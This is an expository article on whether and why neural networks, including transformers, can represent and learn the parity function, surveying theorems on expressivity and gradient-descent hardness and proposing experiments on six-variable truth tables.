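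Investigating this takes little compute. Training a network with 20 times as many parameters as the five-variable one on a billion new six-variable tables would take around 10^16 multiplications. A graphics processor that performs ten trillion a second would finish in about 20 minutes, not counting overhead.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Limited computing power and difficulty with parity seem the most plausible explanations. Both could be true, since learning the parity of 64 bits might take more computation than was available. Several experiments could help separate these explanations, and their results should be compared with the scores that simple guesses would get on uniformly random tables, based on the published counts.

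| Variables | Always guessing the most common value | Guessing from the table's parity alone | Always guessing the most common value, even-weight tables only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.7% | 70.1% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 32.9% | 64.6% | 65.8% |
| 6 | 27.6% | 49.4% | 55.3% |

At four variables, guessing nonlinearity from the full weight scores 73.6%, only slightly more than guessing from whether the weight is odd or even.

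Researchers could report how often a six-variable network's prediction has the right parity, as well as its average error. If parity accuracy were near 50%, a small average error would suggest that parity is the obstacle, while an error no better than always giving the same answer would produce would mean that the network had learned little of anything. With 10,000 test tables, chance alone would rarely take parity accuracy outside the range from 49% to 51%.

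Another test that needs no retraining is to round the network's output to the nearest whole number with the same parity as the table, rather than to the nearest whole number of either parity. If accuracy rose far above 49.4%, that would mean the network had learned the approximate nonlinearity but not its parity.

Training a network only on even-weight tables would test the parity explanation, because all the answers would be even and the network would not need to learn parity. Success at six variables would support the explanation, but only if accuracy was well above 55.3%. The task would also become easier for an unrelated reason, since rounding to the nearest even number tolerates errors of up to 1 instead of 1/2. A fair comparison would therefore be with a network trained on all tables, with its outputs rounded to the correct parity.

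A six-variable network could be given the parity of its 64 input bits as a 65th input, which would leave the distribution of tables and answers unchanged. A second network, given a random extra bit instead, would serve as a control. If only the first network succeeded, computing parity was probably the obstacle. If both failed, the problem could lie elsewhere, although the first network might also have failed to learn how to use the extra bit.

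**Training on parity alone.** The same networks could be trained on the same tables, labelled only as odd or even. If the five-variable design failed at this but reached about 96% on nonlinearity, the more detailed labels must have helped it learn parity as part of nonlinearity.

Repeating each run from many random starting points would show whether failure at six variables is typical or due to unlucky starting points. Researchers could also start the exact network at its correct parameters, add increasing amounts of random noise, and measure how much noise it takes before training no longer recovers the solution. If training recovered only from very small amounts, the main difficulty for that network would be finding the solution from an ordinary random start, and a larger training set would be unlikely to help much.

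## Can neural networks represent parity at all?

A network will fail at parity if no setting of its parameters gives the right answers. This is true of a single neuron, but ordinary layered networks can compute parity exactly with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of modest size. Transformers are harder to analyse, because the same parameters must work at every input length. They can represent parity with two layers but not with one, which researchers proved only in 2026.

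### The limits of perceptrons

A *perceptron* is a neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, showed that a perceptron cannot compute parity, even for two bits. Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t. The parity of 00 is 0, so t must be at least 0. The parities of 10 and 01 are 1, so a and b must each exceed t. Their sum a + b must then exceed 2t, which is at least t. But the parity of 11 is 0, so a + b must also be at most t, which is a contradiction.

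A more elaborate perceptron has a first stage of fixed detectors, each of which reads some of the inputs, and adjusts only the weights on their outputs. Minsky and Papert proved that such a perceptron can compute the parity of d bits only if at least one detector reads all of them. Reordering the bits doesn't change their parity, so we can average the weighted sum that the perceptron compares with its threshold over all orderings without changing its answers. The averaged sum is a polynomial in s, the number of ones, and its degree is at most the largest number of bits that any detector reads. As s rises from 0 to d, the parity changes d times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold d times, which requires a degree of at least d.

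Computing parity with detectors that each take the AND of chosen bits requires an extremely large machine, because it needs one detector for every possible choice of bits. For the sums for odd and even strings to differ by at least 2, the multiplier for the AND of all d bits must also be larger than 2^d, or about 1.8 × 10^19 for 64 bits.

A formula in the same paper leads to a much smaller network. It writes any function of the number of ones as a weighted sum of detectors for "at least one 1", "at least two 1s" and so on. For parity, the weights alternate between 1 and -1. The string 1101 has three ones, so the first three detectors respond and the sum is 1 - 1 + 1 = 1. Each detector is a perceptron that takes every bit as input, so the network has one hidden layer of d neurons. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, credit essentially this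 network to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986).

In *Reading Perceptrons*, Liu (2023) recalls rumours that Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* "killed" neural networks. The parity theorem, at least, rules out only networks whose hidden neurons are each connected to too few input bits.

### An exact ReLU network

The detectors above switch abruptly from 0 to 1, so their slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent has nothing to follow. ReLU neurons, which replace negative sums with zero, can do the same job. For three bits, the parity is

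relu(s) - 2 relu(s - 1) + 2 relu(s - 2).

Each of the three hidden neurons adds up the bits and subtracts a constant.

| Number of ones (s) | relu(s) | -2 relu(s - 1) | 2 relu(s - 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | -4 | 2 | 1 |

The first neuron makes the output rise with s, the number of 1s in the input. Each later neuron reverses the output's direction, so the output alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases. This computes the parity of k bits with k neurons.

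Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, state that k + 1 hidden neurons can represent the parity of any k of the d bits, with multipliers of 0 for the other bits. They write both bits and answers as 1 and -1. Their network needs one more neuron because it adds no constant to its output, which must be 1 when s is zero. The parameters stay modest in size, with the square root of the sum of their squares at most 6k^(3/2), which is 3,072 when k is 64.

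A network of this kind needs about 4,200 parameters to represent parity on the 64-bit truth table of a six-variable function. Even the network Ranga and colleagues used for five variables was far larger, so a shortage of parameters can't explain their failure at six.

### What attention makes difficult

A transformer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers and usually adds a *positional encoding*, which depends on the symbol's position. It then combines information across positions using *attention*. At each position, an *attention head* scores every position, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the lists. A layer consists of one or more heads followed by a small layered network that works on each position separately.

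We can build a new ReLU network for each input length d, but a transformer has to compute parity at every length with one set of parameters. Averaging makes this difficult. An attention head that weights all d bits equally produces s/d, where s is the number of ones, so flipping one bit changes the result by only 1/d.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that a transformer with *hard attention*, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score, cannot compute parity on long enough inputs. For any such transformer, we can fix a small share of the bits, such as 1%, so that the output depends on at most c of the others, where c does not grow with d. The proof chooses these bits layer by layer to attract the highest scores, so that the heads ignore nearly everything else. When d is large enough, some of the remaining bits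 have no effect on the output, although flipping any of them changes the parity. A hard-attention transformer can compute AND, however, because one head can look for a 0, and a single 0 makes the output 0.

Transformers in practice use *soft attention*, which spreads weight over all positions. Hahn proved that, with soft attention, flipping one bit changes the output by at most a constant divided by d. As d grows, odd and even strings must therefore get increasingly similar outputs, and the probability that the transformer assigns to the right answer approaches 1/2. This limits the transformer's confidence but doesn't rule out perfect accuracy, because if we always take the more likely answer, a probability of 0.5001 for the right one is enough.

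### A two-layer solution

Chiang and Cholak used this loophole to build a two-layer transformer that computes parity at every length. They put a marker at position 0, before the d bits, and used a positional encoding that gives i/(d + 1) for position i and records whether i is odd or even. The transformer then works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a head gives all d + 1 positions equal weight, so every position receives s/(d + 1).
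2. A small ReLU network at each position compares this with i/(d + 1) and flags the position where i = s.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between their outputs is positive if the flagged position is odd and negative if it is even.

The string 01101 has three ones, so the transformer flags position 3, which is odd, and outputs 1. The transformer doesn't have to compute whether the number of ones, s, is odd, because the encoding of position s already contains that information.

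Chiang and Cholak implemented the design, and it was perfectly accurate on strings of 1 to 1,000 bits. Its confidence falls as the strings get longer, as Hahn's result predicts. With 999 bits and a typical setting of the second layer's heads, the right answer gets a probability of about 0.5000004. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread, can restore confidence, but only without the small constant that implementations add for numerical stability.

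### Why one layer is not enough

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer computes parity at every length. The proof compares the average sensitivity of parity with that of one-layer transformers. Parity on d bits has average sensitivity d, because flipping any one bit changes the answer.

With one layer, the answer depends only on the outputs of the heads at the last position. The last bit affects all the scores there, so we hold it fixed. Depending on its value, each other bit then adds one of two fixed amounts to a head's weighted total and one of two fixed amounts to the sum of the weights. The head's output is the total divided by the sum, so it is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits.

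These outputs pass through a small network whose size does not depend on d. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that the final answer depends only on the signs (positive, negative or zero) of a fixed number of polynomials in the bits, whose degrees do not grow with d. Kane (2014) proved that, for a random string, the average number of single-bit flips that change the sign of such a polynomial is at most √d times a power of log d. The transformer's answer changes only if one of the signs does, so its average sensitivity has a bound of the same form. For large enough d this bound is less than d, so the transformer can't compute parity.

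Apart from the logarithmic factors, the limit can't be lowered, because one layer with one head can compute *majority* (whether more than half of the bits are ones), and majority's average sensitivity grows in proportion to √d. The head only has to compare s/d with 1/2. For 101 bits, majority's average sensitivity is about 8, compared with 101 for parity.

The same limit rules out high accuracy, although Kozachinskiy and colleagues state only the exact result. Whenever flipping a bit leaves the transformer's answer unchanged, that answer is wrong for one of the two strings, because their parities differ. A transformer with error rate ε on uniformly random strings therefore has an average sensitivity of at least (1 - 2ε)d. Given the limit, a fixed one-layer transformer can't stay above 50% accuracy by any constant margin as d grows.

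The theorem does not rule out a one-layer transformer whose size can grow with d. One head can compute s/d, and a ReLU network with d hidden neurons can then compute the parity using the zigzag described earlier. Adding heads is less efficient if the processing after them is simple. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) proves that if the heads are followed by a ratio of polynomials, the number of heads multiplied by the degree of that ratio must grow in proportion to d.

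*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) gives an argument much like Minsky and Papert's. If the layer has h heads and a linear final step, multiplying out the denominators of the attention weights shows that its output is the sign of a polynomial whose terms each involve at most h bits. So h heads can't compute the parity of h + 1 bits, and 64-bit parity needs at least 64 heads.

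### Four layers under more realistic conditions

Chiang and Cholak's positional encoding includes the total length of the input. Language models commonly use *causal masking*, which prevents each position from using later ones, so that length is unavailable at most positions. According to Kozachinskiy and colleagues, two constructions from 2025 removed this requirement but introduced other restrictions. Kozachinskiy and Steifer's three-layer design did not work with causal masking. Yang and colleagues' two-layer design did, but it used a form of hard attention and omitted the stabilising constant from layer normalisation.

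The four-layer transformer of Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoids all of these. It uses soft attention without layer normalisation, its encoding depends only on the position, and it works with or without causal masking. Like Chiang and Cholak's, it finds position s and checks whether s is odd, but it uses the attention scores to find the position. Two layers condense the count into a number and magnify it, and the next uses that number to give position s a far higher score than any other. That position then gets nearly all of the weight, so the output is close to 1 when s is even and -1 when s is odd, including on very long inputs. Hahn's limit on confidence doesn't apply because the encodings grow with position and the scores can grow with them.

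This part of the construction works only if the input contains at least one 1 but not too many. An extra first layer therefore splits the string into an even number of interleaved strings and adds a 1 to each, which leaves their combined parity unchanged. The transformer computes the parities of these strings in parallel and combines them at the end.

The conditions are realistic for the architecture but less so for the arithmetic. The proof uses exact real numbers, and the encoding of position i includes i^10, which is 10^30 at position 1,000. In the step that picks out position s, each score is a sum of larger terms that mostly cancel. Ignoring constant factors, the gap between the scores of neighbouring positions can be as small as one part in d^3 of those terms, or one in a billion for d = 1,000 bits. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, which may be too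 few to distinguish the scores.

Two or three layers might be enough under the same conditions. Ruling that out would be difficult, since *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) describes proofs that two-layer transformers cannot compute key functions as "far beyond current techniques".

### Existing parameters and findable ones

The impossibility results hold however a network is trained, so no amount of data will make a fixed one-layer transformer compute parity at every length. The constructions show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Minsky and Papert note that the training procedure for a perceptron with fixed detectors finds suitable multipliers whenever there are any. Gradient descent on a network with hidden layers has no such guarantee, and Shoshani and Shamir prove that a noisy version of it fails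 on large parities even though the network can represent them.

Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads and the same positional encoding as their exact solution, but these did not learn parity. To see why the solution might be hard to find, they started from the correct parameters, varied only the multiplier that produces s/(d + 1), and found that the loss oscillated rapidly.

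The construction explains the oscillation. For a string with 500 ones, a multiplier that is 0.2% too large moves the flag from position 500 to 501, which gives the wrong parity. At 0.4%, the flag moves to 502 and the parity is right again, but it is now wrong for a string with 250 ones. The slope of the loss near the solution is therefore a poor guide to the correct value.

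## Why does gradient descent fail to find parities that a network can represent?

Suppose someone picks a hidden set of bit positions and gives us random strings, each labelled with the parity of its bits at those positions. A simple algorithm finds the set quickly and exactly. Gradient descent on an ordinary network usually fails once the set is moderately large, even though the network can represent the answer and the examples contain enough information to find it. It fails because it works with averages over examples, and these averages contain almost no information about a large parity.

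### Finding a hidden parity by elimination

*Gaussian elimination* solves linear equations by subtracting one from another, and it also works modulo 2. Take three bits, and let v1, v2 and v3 be 1 for bits in the hidden set and 0 for the others. Each labelled string gives an equation:

- 110 has the label 1, so v1 + v2 = 1.
- 011 has the label 1, so v2 + v3 = 1.
- 111 has the label 0, so v1 + v2 + v3 = 0.

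Subtracting the first equation from the third leaves v3 = -1, which is 1 modulo 2. The second equation then gives v2 = 0, and the first gives v1 = 1. The hidden set is therefore bits 1 and 3.

Random strings sometimes give redundant equations, but with ten more examples than bits, the chance that the answer is undetermined is below 0.1%. For 64 bits, 74 examples are nearly always enough to identify one of 1.8 × 10^19 possible sets, and solving the equations takes roughly 64^3, or about 260,000, bit operations.

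In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) generated images of 13 × 13 grids, coloured each of the 169 cells black with probability 1/2, and labelled each image by whether the number of black cells was odd. A neural network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons learned the labels of 1,000 training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination could have found the rule from about 180 of those images.

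### Why gradients carry so little signal

As before, we code 0 as 1 and 1 as -1 in both the bits and the answers, so a parity is the product of the bits in its set. On uniformly random strings, any two different parities agree exactly half of the time, even if their sets differ by only one bit, so accuracy doesn't show whether a wrong guess is close.

The same problem affects the gradient. Let F(x) be the network's output, y the right answer, and g(x) the rate at which F(x) changes with one of the parameters. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its derivative with respect to that parameter is

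(average of F(x)g(x)) - (average of y·g(x)).

Only the second term, the correlation between the target parity and g, depends on the right answers. The squares of g's correlations with all 2^d parities add up to the average of g^2, for the same reason that the squares of the Walsh numbers add up to N^2. If that average is 1, the mean squared correlation is 1/2^d, so a typical correlation is about 1/2^(d/2), or 1/32,768 for 30 bits.

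The gradient is nearly the same whichever parity is the target, even when it is large. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves a general version of this. If M candidate targets are uncorrelated with one another, the variance of the gradient over the choice of target is at most G^2/M, where G^2 is a bound on the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The bound applies to every architecture, and a deeper or wider network can help only by increasing G.

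Estimating the gradient from a limited number of examples adds noise. An average over B random examples typically fluctuates by about 1/√B, so detecting a correlation of 1/32,768 takes about a billion examples, about as many as there are 30-bit strings.

An experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They picked a random parity of d bits and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, which is more than enough to represent it. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits it stayed at chance for as long as they could reasonably train.

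Sparse parities are easier to learn because there are fewer of them. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, so the typical correlation can be as large as 1/140, and gradient descent can detect it with a batch of about 20,000 examples.

Gradient descent can fail in this way even without bad local minima, where every small change to the parameters increases the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study *tree tensor networks*, which pass the inputs through a tree of multiplications and can represent any parity. They prove that every local minimum that meets a condition on the size of its parameters is a global minimum, even when the target is a parity. The remaining obstacles are saddle points, where the loss is flat but decreases in some direction further away.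 For a parity on d input bits, they find a half-learned solution near which the loss falls no faster than the distance moved raised to the power d/2. With 64 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by at most about 10^-32, ignoring constant factors. Tree tensor networks are not ordinary ReLU networks, but their difficulty with parity also comes from a flat loss.

### The statistical query bound

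*Statistical query (SQ) learning* is a general model of learning from averages, in which the learner never sees individual examples. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) defines it as follows. The learner chooses a function φ, with values between 0 and 1, and a tolerance τ, and receives a number within τ of the average of φ over the data. Gradient descent fits this model because each entry of the gradient is an average over the data, and a limited batch of examples gives that average only approximately.

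Kearns proved in 1998 that no efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithm can learn all parities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an informal version of the bound, in which the learner needs either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

The average of a query φ over labelled examples is the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the target parity and the target's correlation with a function whose values lie between -1/2 and 1/2. The squares of that function's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1/4, so at most 1/(4τ^2) parities can have a correlation larger than the tolerance τ. For every other parity, the target-independent part is within τ of the true average, so it is an acceptable answer. If the learner always receives that answer, each query rules out at most 1/(4τ^2) candidates out of 2^d. With a tolerance of 0.001, ruling out all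 but one of the 64-bit parities takes about 74 trillion queries.

Gaussian elimination is not an SQ algorithm because it uses individual examples, not just averages over them. It also needs every label to be correct. If each label had a 10% chance of being wrong, 64 equations would all be correct only about 0.1% of the time. Kearns introduced the SQ model to study learning methods that tolerate such noise, and averages tolerate it well. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels, but it takes subexponential time, whereas elimination on clean labels is fast.

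Shoshani and Shamir point out two gaps between Kearns's theorem and the failures researchers see in practice. One is that the theorem allows the errors in the averages to be as misleading as possible, within the tolerance. But in ordinary *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which uses one example or a small batch at each step, the errors come from the random choice of examples.

The other gap matters more for nonlinearity. Kearns's theorem is about learners that must be able to find any parity, and it implies only that some parity is hard for each of them. But the parity of a whole truth table is one fixed function. A program that always returns full parity learns it without any queries, so the theorem does not explain why networks struggle with it. The gradient-variance bound has the same limitation, because with only one candidate function, M = 1 and the bound is just G^2. Shalev-Shwartz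 and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that a suitable recurrent network can learn full parity.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) addresses the first gap. It analyses unmodified SGD with one new example per step, and shows that a two-layer network cannot learn certain periodic functions of a hidden weighted sum from polynomially many examples. Parity is also periodic, since it alternates as the number of ones increases, but the functions in the paper take continuous inputs instead of bits. In the proof, each gradient's signal is so weak compared with the noise that the first layer's multipliers follow nearly a random walk and take a very long time to line up with the hidden sum.

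Barzilai and Shamir also give examples in which SQ bounds overestimate how hard a problem is for SGD, so such a bound is evidence of difficulty but not proof that SGD will fail.

### Why one fixed parity can be hard

Symmetry closes part of the second gap. Most networks draw all their initial first-layer weights from the same distribution, so no input position is special. If training can learn the parity of the first 32 bits out of 64, it can also learn the parity of any other 32. There are about 1.8 × 10^18 such parities, and the earlier bounds limit any method that can learn all of them from noisy averages.

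Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, develop this argument for many kinds of symmetry. The argument weakens as the parity approaches full size, because there are fewer parities of that size. With 64 input bits, there are only 64 parities of 63 bits and one parity of all 64. They show that fully connected networks trained by noisy gradient descent can learn to predict a parity slightly better than chance when its size is within a constant of either 0 or d, the number of input bits. That result uses specially chosen initial weights and neurons, so it doesn't mean that ordinary networks can learn full parity.

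They also study ordinary SGD on one fixed function, the sum of all the recoded bits modulo 8, which is equivalent to the number of ones modulo 4. They prove that fully connected networks with Gaussian initial weights cannot learn this function from noisy labels in polynomial time, assuming that finding a hidden parity from noisy labels is hard, as cryptographers believe. The proof again uses symmetry. Positive and negative initial weights are equally likely, so a network that could learn the function could also learn it after someone secretly flipped an arbitrary set of input bits. Finding that set would solve the noisy parity problem. The argument does not work for parity itself, because flipping a set of bits either leaves the parity unchanged or reverses it on every input.

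Shoshani and Shamir prove failure for full parity, and for every other fixed parity that is large enough. Their network has one hidden layer of h ReLU neurons. Its loss is the average of -F(x)y, which is -1 for a network that computes the parity exactly and 0 for one whose output is uncorrelated with it. The initial parameters are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and each of T training steps adds fresh Gaussian noise of the same size to every parameter. The theorem covers parities of k out of d bits if d is at least 30 and

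k ≥ 72 ln(6hdσ) and k ≥ 72 ln(5hdσ^2(T + 1)).

The loss after training is then within e^(-k/18) of zero, with probability at least 1 - (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)e^(-k/18), where η is the step size. Training on a very large parity therefore achieves essentially nothing unless the number of steps is exponential in k.

The constants matter when we apply this result to truth tables. For 512 hidden neurons and σ = 1, the first condition alone requires a full parity of at least 1,082 bits, and the second requires more bits as training gets longer.

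| Training steps | Smallest full parity that the theorem covers | Variables in the smallest truth table that is long enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,121 bits | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1,594 bits | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,111 bits | 12 |

The theorem therefore does not explain a failure at six variables, where the table has 64 bits. Less noise would not change this, because at 64 bits the guaranteed probability drops below zero after 33 steps. The theorem also assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every step, which is far more than researchers would normally add. It is better evidence for how difficulty grows with size than for the size at which learning becomes difficult.

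The proof relies on the gradient being tiny for nearly all parameter settings. The added noise then dominates, and the parameters follow a random walk that is very unlikely to reach the few settings where the gradient is large.

### The effect of the initial weights

The gradient depends on how well the parity correlates with whether a ReLU neuron is active, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. The gradient can be large when every weight is 1 or -1, because the correlation is then fairly large, but with Gaussian weights the correlation is usually very small.

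If a neuron's multipliers w and its input string x are both written as 1s and -1s, the weighted sum determines the parity of x, meaning whether x contains an odd or even number of -1s. When x and w have length d and differ in D positions, the sum is d - 2D. Flipping any bit of x changes D by exactly one, so D switches between odd and even whenever the parity of x does. For example, if w = (1, -1, 1) and x = (-1, -1, 1), the sum is 1, so D = 1. Since w contains an odd number of -1s and differs from x in an odd number of positions, x must contain an even number of -1s, and it contains two. With Gaussian multipliers, flipping different bits changes the sum by different amounts, so this pattern disappears.

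We can calculate the correlations exactly for odd numbers of bits, where the sum of 1s and -1s cannot be zero. The Gaussian figures come from the formula in Shoshani and Shamir's proof. They are root mean squares over random multipliers, with no constant added to the weighted sum.

| Bits | Correlation with full parity, multipliers of 1 and -1 | Correlation with full parity, Gaussian multipliers |
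|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.060 |
| 7 | 0.156 | 0.027 |
| 9 | 0.137 | 0.012 |

The first set of correlations shrinks roughly as 0.4/√d, so at 63 bits they would still be about 0.05, and a few hundred examples would be enough to detect them. The Gaussian correlations more than halve with every two added bits. Even if they only halved, they would be below one ten-billionth at 63 bits. Shoshani and Shamir prove a much weaker bound for this case, about 0.0009, which suggests that the difficulty begins at much smaller sizes than their theorem covers.

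Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, prove that this difference decides whether a two-layer ReLU network learns full parity. Their simplest positive result keeps the first layer fixed at random 1s and -1s, starts the output multipliers at zero, and takes a single step of gradient descent on the average over all inputs, with the same loss as Shoshani and Shamir. It works as follows:

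1. The step gives each hidden neuron an output multiplier proportional to its correlation with full parity. These all have the same size, and their signs depend only on the parity of the neuron's own multipliers.
2. For any input x, the network then adds up its neurons' outputs with those signs. If it had one neuron for every possible string of 1s and -1s, the total would be exactly proportional to the parity of x.
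3. A large random sample of neurons approximates this total closely enough to get its sign right for every one of the 2^d inputs at once.

Learning is exact unless the initial weights are unfavorable, which happens with probability at most 2e^(-d). The proof requires a number of neurons that grows as d^4, which is about 17 million at 64 bits before constant factors. If the neurons' outputs are capped at 5, the number grows only as d^2, or 4,096 at 64 bits.

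Abbe and colleagues also prove that SGD can reach perfect accuracy in a polynomial number of steps, and that small Gaussian perturbations of the initial weights, up to a constant divided by d, do not prevent this. But with fully Gaussian initial weights, noisy gradient descent stays exponentially close to 50% accuracy. This holds for every parity of at least half of the bits, as long as the numbers of neurons and steps are less than exponential in d. It also holds for full parity when the initial weights are 1s and -1s plus sufficiently large Gaussian noise. The effect of intermediate perturbations is an open question.

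Their experiments used a more realistic network with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 neurons, and trained all the layers by SGD in batches of 64. They repeated each experiment with seven random seeds. At 50 bits, networks with initial weights of 1 and -1, scaled to suit the size of each layer, learned full parity. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 to these weights before scaling still allowed some learning, but larger amounts prevented it. At 100, 150 and 200 bits, even the small amounts prevented learning.

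Networks also failed to learn when Abbe and colleagues drew the initial weights from -2, -1, 1 and 2, or set at least a fifth of them to zero. The counting argument suggests that this is because the bits no longer affect a neuron's sum equally. Flipping a bit with a weight of 2 changes the sum by 4, flipping one with a weight of 1 changes it by 2, and flipping one with a weight of zero doesn't change it.

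The choice of initial weights made no significant difference for parities of three or five bits out of 50. The network has to learn which bits matter in these parities, and initial weights of 1 and -1 give no information about that. They help with full parity because they build in, before training, the fact that the answer depends equally on every bit. Standard software usually draws initial weights from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, so an ordinary network would not have this advantage.

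### A network that can carry out elimination

Specially designed networks can learn even hidden parities. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, if the network has the right structure and initial weights. Neither depends on the target, so the designer doesn't have to know which parity the network will learn.

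The construction relies on training with one example at a time. The gradient from a single example contains details of that example, so training can store them in the network's parameters for the rest of the network to process. Averaging the gradient over many examples blends their details together. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent on the full average, with a tiny amount of noise, cannot learn random parities on any network of polynomial size. For large enough d, its accuracy stays below 1/2 + 2^(-d/10) for at least 2^(d/10) steps. For 64-bit inputs, 2^(d/10) would be only 84 steps, so this theorem too is informative only for much longer inputs.

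This explains why every proof that SGD fails needs some restriction on the network or its initial weights. It has little bearing on practice, though, because the designer has effectively programmed the network to run a learning algorithm, and SGD only supplies the data. Anyone who knows enough to build such a network could run Gaussian elimination instead.

### Inputs that are not uniform

The arguments about uncorrelated parities rely on the strings being uniformly random. If some strings are more common than others, a parity can correlate with its individual bits, and gradient descent can then find the parity.

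*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) constructs an example in which the label is the parity of k hidden bits, where k is odd. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the hidden bits are all 0 or all 1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits are random. Since k is odd, the label in this second half always equals each hidden bit. Each hidden bit therefore agrees with the label on 75% of all inputs, while every other bit agrees on 50%.

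Because of this difference, the first step of gradient descent gives some neurons nearly equal multipliers on the hidden bits and much smaller multipliers on the other bits, so these neurons approximately count the 1s among the hidden bits. Later steps combine these neurons to compute the parity, much as the exact ReLU network does. The result also applies to uniform inputs. They make up half of all inputs, so an overall error rate of 1% means an error rate of at most 2% on them.

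The proof requires k to be at most a constant multiple of the tenth root of d. If that constant were 1, the proof would cover a three-bit parity only if the input had at least 59,049 bits. In an experiment inspired by the theory, Daniely and Malach trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to tell whether the sum of three handwritten digits was odd or even. It reached almost 80% accuracy, while methods that train only a linear layer on fixed features barely beat chance. Doing better than chance is therefore much easier than learning exactly, even on a small parity.

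A non-uniform sample could make parity easier to detect, which is another reason why it matters how Ranga and colleagues sampled their truth tables.

### What the theorems do not cover

**Other losses.** Both proofs that gradient descent fails to learn full parity from Gaussian initial weights take the average of -F(x)y as the loss, which researchers rarely use in practice. Shoshani and Shamir's result for squared error covers only a single neuron. One ReLU neuron can reduce the error by a fraction 1/(8k^2) when k is even, or about 0.003% for 64 bits, and they show that for large k noisy gradient descent doesn't achieve even that reduction. Abbe and colleagues found numerically that the signal also stays small for *hinge loss*, a common choice for yes-or-no answers, but they did not prove it.

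Adaptive optimisers such as Adam adjust the size of each parameter's steps according to its recent gradients. For hidden parities, this makes little difference to the SQ argument, because Adam still gets information about the target only through gradients. The proofs for fixed parities may not apply to Adam, because they require the parameters to follow something close to a symmetric random walk, and adjusting each parameter separately could break that symmetry. Even then, Adam might not help in practice, because increasing the size of a step amplifies the noise along with the signal.

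Abbe and colleagues' general condition for failure applies to networks of any depth with a linear last layer, but their proof that full parity meets this condition covers only two-layer networks. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard to learn for an extremely broad class of architectures, and leave identifying that class as an open problem.

Most of these theorems assume that training either averages over all possible inputs or uses new examples at every step. Researchers more often train repeatedly on a fixed set, where a network can lower its loss by memorising the labels, as the one trained on 169-cell images did. The gradients are then large enough to change the network's predictions, but the changes may not bring it closer to the rule. Abbe and Boix-Adserà state that their result on counting modulo 4 extends to fixed training sets, but the proofs about full parity with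 Gaussian weights do not cover such sets.

For a table of 64 bits, the 50-bit experiments of Abbe and colleagues are therefore more relevant than any of the theorems. They also suggest a simple way to test why the networks of Ranga and colleagues failed at six variables. Researchers could train those networks as before, but with initial first-layer weights of 1 and -1. If the networks then succeeded, the main obstacle was probably the difficulty of detecting parity from ordinary initial weights. Another failure would be harder to interpret, because weights that help with parity might not help with the rest of the computation.

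## How does accuracy on parity change as inputs are added?

A network trained on parity usually either learns the rule and scores close to 100% or stays near 50%. Adding input bits makes more training runs fail, but seldom lowers accuracy gradually. The input length at which most runs fail depends on how many of the bits affect the answer and on how much data and training the network gets.

### The number of candidate sets

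When the label is the parity of k hidden bits out of d input bits, there are C(d, k) possible hidden sets, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. With d = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets for k = 3 and about 10.3 billion for k = 10.

Identifying the correct set of ten bits takes less than twice as many examples as identifying the correct set of three. A wrong candidate agrees with the label on half of all strings, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 24 examples, the chance that any wrong three-bit set still fits is about 0.1%. For ten-bit sets, it takes 43 examples to reduce the chance to the same level. But a program that checks every candidate has to check about half a million times as many ten-bit sets as three-bit sets.

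Gaussian elimination avoids this search, but it fails when some labels are wrong. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers believe the computation grows as d^(ck), for some constant c, for algorithms that can handle wrong labels. That growth is not much slower than it is for trying every set.

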